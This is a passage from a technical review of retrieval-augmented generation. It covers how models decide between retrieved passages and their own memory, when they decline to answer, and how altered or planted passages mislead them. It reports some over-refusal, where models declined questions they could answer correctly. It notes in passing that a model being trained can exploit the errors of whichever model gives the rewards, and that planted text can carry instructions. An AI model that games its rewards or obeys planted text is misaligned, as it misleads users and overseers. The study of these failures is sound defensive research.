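| 75% | 37.4 | 5.8 | 48.8 |
| 100% | 99.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

More answering data generally increased over-answering, and more abstention data increased over-abstention. An even split between the two gave the best strict accuracy for Llama, and the two other models also did best near an even split. A second reward scheme, which penalised wrong answers as heavily as needless refusals, showed the same pattern.

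The last row shows that a model can completely lose the ability to decline to answer if training never rewards declining. This may be a risk with datasets such as CANOE's and Context-DPO's, in which every passage has an answer. However, the experiment used different data and rewards from either method, so it doesn't show that they would cause over-answering as severe as this.

### Shortcuts from mismatched sources

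An even split of sufficient and insufficient passages isn't enough if the two kinds come from different sources. In one run, Zhang and colleagues took all the sufficient passages from questions that need several facts and all the insufficient ones from SQuAD, and in a second they swapped the sources. In a third run, each question appeared with both a sufficient and an insufficient passage. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's errors in percent.

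| Training data | Several facts: over-answering | Several facts: over-abstention | SQuAD: over-answering | SQuAD: over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Sufficient from several-fact questions, insufficient from SQuAD | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Sufficient from SQuAD, insufficient from several-fact questions | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
| Both passages for each question | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

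When the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different datasets, the model seems to have learned to tell the datasets apart. It answered questions that resembled one dataset and declined those that resembled the other, largely regardless of what the passage contained. A company could make the same mistake by taking its answerable questions from product manuals and its unanswerable ones from customer emails.

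Paired training also improved results on ConFiQA, which the training data didn't include. With counterfactual passages, Llama gave the supported answer 47.0% of the time, up from 29.6%. Qwen3-4B improved only from 36.9% to 40.7% and declined to answer more of these questions than before. Learning when to decline therefore doesn't fully resolve conflicts between the passage and the model's memory.

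Scores changed little on most tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following. After paired training, Qwen3-4B had the largest loss on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, at about four points.

Even with matched pairs, a model may learn a shortcut. For SQuAD, a language model rewrote only the insufficient passages, so training could teach a model to decline whenever a passage reads as if a language model had edited it. The SQuAD and ConFiQA tests wouldn't reveal this because they use the same kind of rewriting. An engineer can reduce the risk by having the same rewriting model lightly edit the sufficient passages too.

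### Composing the data

The mix suggested for preference pairs, with edited passages, ordinary ones and ones without the evidence, also suits reinforcement learning for a strict system. These experiments add some rules, though no one has tested them together:

- **Match the passages.** Those with and without the answer should be alike in length, style and source.
- **Make about half of the passages insufficient.** Equal shares of the three kinds would make only a third of them insufficient.
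- **Make some of the insufficient passages from counterfactual ones.** Otherwise, false content could become a signal to answer.
- **Reward every kind of reply that users need.** If they want summaries, train on long answers as well as short ones, and read a sample for copied text and padding.
- **Choose questions of middling difficulty.** Sample several answers to each before training, and drop most of the questions on which all the answers earn the same reward.
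- **Keep the final judge separate.** Use a different model, or people, to check the results, since training can exploit the mistakes of whichever model gives the rewards.

Step rewards are worth adding when users will read the reasoning or a later stage of the system relies on it. For short answers alone, a reward that a program can check is simpler and accounts for much of the gain, provided it gives credit for declining to answer.

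## Handling passages that are wrong, irrelevant or planted

Most of the methods described so far make a model follow its passages more closely. But retrieval sometimes returns pages that are outdated or on the wrong subject and, where outsiders can publish or edit text, pages planted to mislead. A system that answers only from the retrieved passages will repeat their false claims and decline to answer when they are irrelevant, even if the model could have answered correctly without them.

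### What obedience costs

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, September 2026) measured this drawback on a small system. A compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B received three passages with each question and had to answer only from them or reply "Not enough information". The 37 questions were mostly about well-known facts, such as where the Eiffel Tower stands. Each row of the table gives percentages of 147 runs.

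| What the model received | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Three retrieved passages, unaltered | 77.6 | 12.2 |
| No passage | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| Three true passages on other subjects | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The model was about six points more accurate without passages than with clean ones. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" from memory but "Not enough information" when retrieval missed the relevant text. The comparison isn't exact because the runs without passages needed a different prompt that told the model to use its own knowledge.

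The last row used the same instruction as the first. All 147 refusals were therefore right under a strict policy, but under a truth-seeking policy most of them withheld an answer the model could have given correctly.

Fasolino also altered the retrieved passages by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting "not". Among questions that the model answered correctly from clean text, it failed to give the right answer 36% of the time when one passage was altered, 54% with two and 72% with all three. The paper calls these responses "fooled", but many were refusals. With three altered passages, the model declined to answer 63% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained an altered value. In more than half of all the responses that contained an altered value, the model also declined to commit to an answer, so a refusal doesn't prove that a model has detected a false statement.

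The increase from 36% to 72% is also less certain than it looks, because the three figures cover different sets of questions. The program could alter a passage only if it found a suitable name, number or verb in it.

Fasolino considers an attacker who edits text after retrieval. Other attackers may be able to publish a false page that the retriever will find, and Fasolino cites earlier work in which a small number of such pages steered a system's answers. Planted text can also contain instructions instead of false facts, which is a separate security problem that choosing between the model's memory and the passage doesn't solve.

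### Small errors get through more easily

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested how wrong a document must be before a model rejects it. They used 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, and changed the answer in each source text by varying amounts. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The source gives 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It accepted 30 mg from the original document and 45 mg from an altered one. When the document gave 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again.

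| Model | Repeated a wrong document although its memory was right (%) | Used a right document although its memory was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.9 | 79.3 |

These models are now several generations old. The experiment's more lasting findings are that models adopted a wrong value less often when it was further from the truth or when they were more confident in their own answer. Plausible mistakes, such as 45 mg, are therefore the hardest to stop.

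Newer models may be better at resisting incorrect passages. *IRB* (2026) reports that frontier models with the right answer in memory in effect relied on it over incorrect retrieved text, and that reasoning models made fewer errors in this situation than other models. But a sufficiently misleading passage can still greatly reduce accuracy. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. When the only passage supplied was the misconception, the model answered 15.0% of the questions correctly.

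A five-step prompt raised the figure to 62.0%. The model stated the passage's answer and its own, compared them, identified the claim behind any conflict, checked that claim against established facts, and then decided. Chen, Qian and colleagues didn't test the model on the questions without a passage, so it isn't clear how many of the lost answers the model could have given on its own.

They also ran the prompt on 2,250 questions, each with a clean and an altered passage. The results are accuracies in percent.

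| Prompt | Clean passage | Altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.9 | 63.0 |
| Five steps | 67.2 | 78.1 |

The prompt gained 15 points on altered passages and lost 18 on clean ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than 54% of the passages are wrong, which is true of few collections. A simple instruction to override the passage when it conflicts with established facts scored 73.5% on altered passages, achieving more than two-thirds of the prompt's gain, but the paper doesn't report its score on clean ones.

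Even with the plain prompt, altered passages helped the model, which scored only 44.7% on these questions without any passage. Many of the altered passages evidently still contained useful evidence.

### Seven methods on three kinds of passage

A method built for conflicts can fail when the passage is irrelevant. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods across 11 models, using relevant, conflicting and irrelevant passages. Three of the methods were prompting, fine-tuning and COIECD. A fourth was a multi-agent procedure that uses separate model calls to check whether the passage is relevant and whether the answer is faithful to it. Two more were versions of PH3, which weakens the attention units that carry information from either the passage or the model's memory. The seventh, adaptive contrastive decoding (ACD), blends the predictions made with and without the passage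 according to the model's uncertainty.

When the passage was relevant or conflicting, the benchmark gave a model a point for giving the passage's answer. When the passage was irrelevant, the model earned a point for repeating its closed-book answer, right or wrong. This scoring rewards models that follow any passage containing an answer and otherwise rely on memory. Refusing to answer from an irrelevant passage counts as a failure unless the model also refused without the passage, even though a system meant to answer only from supplied text should refuse.

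On Natural Questions and real fact-checking claims, each method's average overall gain was close to zero. The version of PH3 that favours the passage improved results on conflicting passages but worsened them on irrelevant ones, and ACD had the opposite effect. Prompting and the multi-agent procedure were the most stable. On short invented facts, several methods brought models close to a perfect score on conflicting passages, but these gains didn't carry over to the realistic datasets.

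The table shows the best trade-offs on Natural Questions, in percent. For each entry, no other tested combination of model and method did better in one column without doing worse in the other.

| Model and method | Relevant and conflicting passages | Irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned | 74.2 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned, with ACD | 67.7 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, base, with ACD | 65.9 | 57.6 |
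| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned, multi-agent | 59.1 | 73.3 |

The fact-checking set can't show the same trade-off reliably, because only 0.4% of its 4,302 test items (about 17) have irrelevant passages. The scores of 94% and 100% reported for those items therefore mean little.

### Which source to believe in a disagreement

A truth-seeking system needs some basis for choosing a source. Let r be the probability that the passage is right and m the probability that the model's memory is right, and assume that their errors are independent. If exactly one of them is right, there are two possibilities:

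- The passage is right and memory is wrong, with probability r(1 − m).
- The passage is wrong and memory is right, with probability (1 − r)m.

The probability that the passage is the right one is therefore:

P(passage right) = r(1 − m) / [r(1 − m) + (1 − r)m]

Suppose memory is right 80% of the time. If the passage is right 90% of the time, the formula gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, so the system should follow the passage. If the passage is right only 70% of the time, the formula gives 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or 37%, so the system should follow memory. The result is above one half exactly when the passage's accuracy, r, is greater than memory's accuracy, m.

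| Memory reliability (m) | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 11% | 32% | 84% |
| 0.80 | 37% | 69% | 96% |
| 0.50 | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.10 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

A model should rely on even a mediocre passage when its own memory is worse, but it should prefer a memory that is right 95% of the time to a passage that is right 90% of the time.

Sources can also disagree when both are wrong. If r and m are both 0.6 and two wrong answers never coincide, each source is right in 37.5% of disagreements, and neither is right in the remaining 25%. The system should therefore decline to answer in these disagreements if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns.

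The values of r and m have to fit the question. A model may be right about 80% of general facts but almost never about last week's prices. Planted text creates the opposite problem, because a collection that is 99% accurate overall can still return a false passage for the one question an attacker targeted.

### Trust as an explicit setting

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, published in October, build a system around this kind of calculation. They write the decision as a sum:

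log odds that the passage is right = prior + evidence

The prior reflects how often each source is right when the two conflict. If their errors are independent, it is the logarithm of r(1 − m) / [(1 − r)m], where r is the probability that the retrieved passage is right and m is the probability that the model's memory is right. The evidence is anything about the particular question that is more likely when one source is right than when the other is.

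The divergence that AdaCAD uses to set its strength doesn't provide such evidence, because swapping the two predictions leaves it unchanged. Pham and Tran tested this on their own benchmark, GRACE, which is unrelated to the reasoning-step benchmark of the same name described earlier. Each question comes with four versions of a set of linked facts from Wikidata: correct, missing a necessary fact, with a false fact in place of the true one, or with both flaws. With false facts, AdaCAD's strength for Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.375 when the model could answer correctly without the context and 0.367 when it couldn't.

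When Llama was given false context for questions it could answer without context, it answered wrongly 20% of the time with ordinary prompting, 48% with CAD and 70% with AdaCAD. It answered correctly only 11% to 13% of the time with each of the three, so contrastive decoding mostly turned refusals into errors. When the context was correct, AdaCAD performed best of all the methods.

Pham and Tran conclude that no fixed rule can suit every collection. Their score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If a method scores 70 with correct contexts and −60 with false ones, its average score is 70f − 60(1 − f), where f is the share of contexts that are correct. The average is 57 at f = 0.9 and −34 at f = 0.2. A system that knows f can switch rules as f changes.

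Their own system takes four steps:

1. The model writes notes on what it knows about the supplied facts, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. A note that recurs is more likely to be true.
2. A small trained network estimates how reliable and useful each note is, and the system words it with matching confidence.
3. The model reads the question, the unedited context and the notes, then reports what the context supports, what it knows itself and how the two relate.
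4. A trained selector estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, adjusts it for the user's trust setting and returns the best candidate only if its probability exceeds one half.

The trust setting, π, is the share of passage answers that the user expects to be right. The selector learned from data in which this share was 0.25, so the adjustment is:

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit 0.25

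The logit is the logarithm of a probability's odds. If the selector gives a passage's answer a probability of 40%, setting π to 0.75 raises it to 86%, and setting π to 0.1 lowers it to 18%. The adjustment is exact only if the selector's probabilities are accurate and the new collection differs from the training data in this share alone.

On GRACE, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 35.0 with Llama, while the best of the other methods scored 29.4 and 27.5. Removing the notes lowered the system's scores by 22 and 14 points. These are development results, and the system was given the true share of correct contexts.

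ClashEval, an outside test run with a plan fixed in advance, was harder. In this test, 89% of the documents contained an altered answer. With Llama, the system scored −29.1, which was 11 points better than ordinary prompting but still meant more wrong answers than right ones. GenRead, an older method that ignores the document, scored −9.5, partly because it declined to answer 62% of the questions. The selector was badly overconfident on this unfamiliar kind of text. It assigned its answers an average probability of 49%, but 18% were right.

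### Judging each question separately

A trust setting applies to a whole collection. Other methods try to estimate which source to believe in each case, using the question, the passage and the model's behaviour.

In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use **situated faithfulness** to mean giving the right answer whether the passage is right or wrong. They average a model's accuracy with true passages and its accuracy with false ones. A false passage can't supply missing knowledge, so they cap accuracy with false passages at the model's closed-book accuracy. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly without a passage can therefore average at most 90%.

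One approach has the model write a closed-book answer and a passage-based answer, then reason about which deserves more confidence. Another extracts a confidence score and applies a fixed rule to choose between the answers. Reasoning worked better for the stronger models, improving on an ordinary RAG prompt by up to 24.2 points for GPT-4o and 17.8 for GPT-4o mini. Fixed rules worked better for Llama-3-8B until training improved its reasoning.

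The training, called CR-DPO, uses preference pairs, as SCOPE does, but compares arguments instead of answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues tell the model which source is right and use its explanation of why as the preferred text. They then tell it that the wrong source is right and use that explanation as the rejected text. Llama-3-8B improved by 8.9 points on average, with gains on datasets it hadn't trained on. Half of the test passages were false, so scepticism helped more in these tests than it would with most real collections.

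**TCR**, the method in *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), computes three signals: whether the passage matches the question's subject, whether it is factually consistent, and whether the model could answer without it. It passes the signals to the model as vectors placed before the prompt, along with 20 trained vectors. When the third signal was below 0.3, models replaced their closed-book answer with the passage's about 42% of the time, compared with 4% when it was above 0.7.

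On Natural Questions with a single web page as context, TCR raised Llama-3-8B to 54.8%, against 51.2% for the next best method. The abstract's main claim about misleading passages is that TCR cut by 29.3 points the rate at which they override the model. But the results table marks lower values as better and lists 61.9 for TCR and 19.5 for a plain prompt on one test, so either the label or the claim must be wrong. In Pham and Tran's comparison on GRACE, TCR scored 17.0 with Llama, below ordinary prompting at 27.5.

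**TrustMargin.** Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, start from two finished answers, one closed-book (y_D) and one written with the passages (y_R). Their method needs no training and chooses between them using two margins:

M_prior = ℓ_D(y_R) − ℓ_D(y_D)

M_bind = [ℓ_R(y_R) − ℓ_C(y_R)] − [ℓ_R(y_D) − ℓ_C(y_D)]

Each ℓ is an answer's average log probability per token. The model is given only the question for ℓ_D, the question and passages for ℓ_R, and only the passages for ℓ_C. M_prior measures how plausible the passage's answer was from the model's memory alone. M_bind measures whether an answer fits the question, because subtracting ℓ_C removes credit for words that are merely prominent in the passages. The system returns the passage's answer if M_prior + 0.5 · M_bind is above −1.5.

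In the World Cup example, suppose the model's closed-book probabilities are 70% for "Two" and 30% for "Three", and the passage's answer is "Three". M_prior is then −0.85. If M_bind is 0.4, the total is −0.65 and the system correctly returns "Three". If the closed-book probabilities are instead 95% and 5%, M_prior falls to −2.94 and the total to −2.74, so the system returns the outdated answer, "Two".

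On two sets of complex questions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged an F1 of 37.3 without passages, 36.3 with them and 42.6 with TrustMargin. Always choosing the better of the answers with and without passages would have gained 13.0 points over using the better source alone, and TrustMargin gained 5.4. It can't help when both answers are wrong, and it needs the model's probability for a given text under several prompts, which many commercial interfaces don't provide.

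**Intent-Guided Decoding.** Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, let the user's instruction set the initial trust in the passage: 0.9 for a strict request and 0.3 for a truth-seeking one. The model makes three predictions for each token, from the full prompt, from a relevant excerpt with an order to follow it, and from memory. The last is an average over three closed-book prompts. The method combines them as follows:

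p_final(v) ∝ p_full(v) × [p_excerpt(v) / p_memory(v)]^λ

A positive λ pushes the output towards the passage and a negative one towards memory. The method keeps λ near zero unless predictions from the excerpt and from memory differ, and adjusts it for confidence and for how well the chosen source is supported. Before decoding, a filter returns the memorised answer if most closed-book prompts produce it, predictions from memory strongly favour it and the full prompt doesn't favour the passage's answer.

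The table gives accuracy in truth-seeking mode, in percent, averaged over three datasets of each kind. Ordinary RAG received the same truth-seeking instruction.

| Model | Method | Ordinary passages | Misleading passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary RAG | 84.7 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Intent-Guided Decoding | 82.3 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Ordinary RAG | 86.2 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Intent-Guided Decoding | 81.4 | 73.9 |
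| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary RAG | 83.7 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Intent-Guided Decoding | 79.7 | 58.8 |

By these averages, the method gives a net gain once misleading passages make up about 5% of the total for Qwen3-32B, 10% for Qwen2.5-14B and 15% for Llama. These thresholds are far lower than the five-step prompt's 54%, though the tests differ. The largest single gain was 65.4 points, for Qwen3-32B on one of the misleading sets. In strict mode, the method also made models follow false passages more often. Qwen2.5-14B's score on NQ-Swap, where the passage's answer counted as correct, rose from 63.0% to 81.0%.

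These tests favoured memory, since the models could answer from memory 67% to 82% of the questions that came with misleading passages. Jin and colleagues also tested the situated-faithfulness methods. With Qwen2.5-14B on ordinary SQuAD passages, the reasoning version scored 14.2%, while ordinary RAG scored 94.2%. A drop this large suggests a problem with the prompt or with reading the answers, so the comparison is weak evidence about that method.

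### When overriding the passage defeats the purpose

The model has little reliable memory of private records and recent facts, so the decision rule strongly favours the passage. With m = 0.1, even a collection that is right only 70% of the time should be right in 95% of the disagreements where one source is right. A model that overrides the passage in these cases brings back the errors that retrieval was meant to correct.

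Several of the same experiments show this. Jin and colleagues' five models answered 24% to 32% of the SQuAD questions correctly without a passage, so a general preference for memory would leave most answers wrong. Pham and Tran tested their system on yes-or-no questions about housing law, 60% of which Qwen answered wrongly from memory. The system scored 2.0, while ordinary prompting scored 11.4. Raising the trust setting to 0.99 brought the system's score to 8.8, still below ordinary prompting.

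The model's confidence can't resolve these cases. TrustMargin, like ARR, keeps an outdated answer if the model's confidence in it is high enough. The passage's date may be better evidence. If the passage is recent and the fact could have changed since training, the model's confidence should get little weight.

Strict systems also make errors easier to trace. If a wrong price comes from a document, someone can find and correct it, and later answers that use the document will improve. If the model overrides documents on its own judgement, correcting the document may have no effect.

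Deployed products differ widely in how often they fall back on memory. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested systems on gaps in their documents and found violation rates from 0% to 98%, depending on the policy. On other questions, about 2% of answers were wrong, and nearly all of those came with retrieved evidence. Often the system answered even though the retrieved text didn't settle the question. A citation therefore doesn't show that the passage supports the answer.

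An engineer can estimate r and m before choosing a method by testing the system on a few hundred real questions. People establish the right answers, which are then compared with what the retrieved passages support and with the model's closed-book answers. Each kind of source and subject should have its own estimates, since an internal price list and an open web search need different settings. Where r is clearly higher than m, the system should follow the passage. Where they are close, it can show the user both answers and where each came from. For sources that outsiders can edit, an average isn't enough, and the system should look for support from a second, independent source before repeating a claim that contradicts the model's memory.
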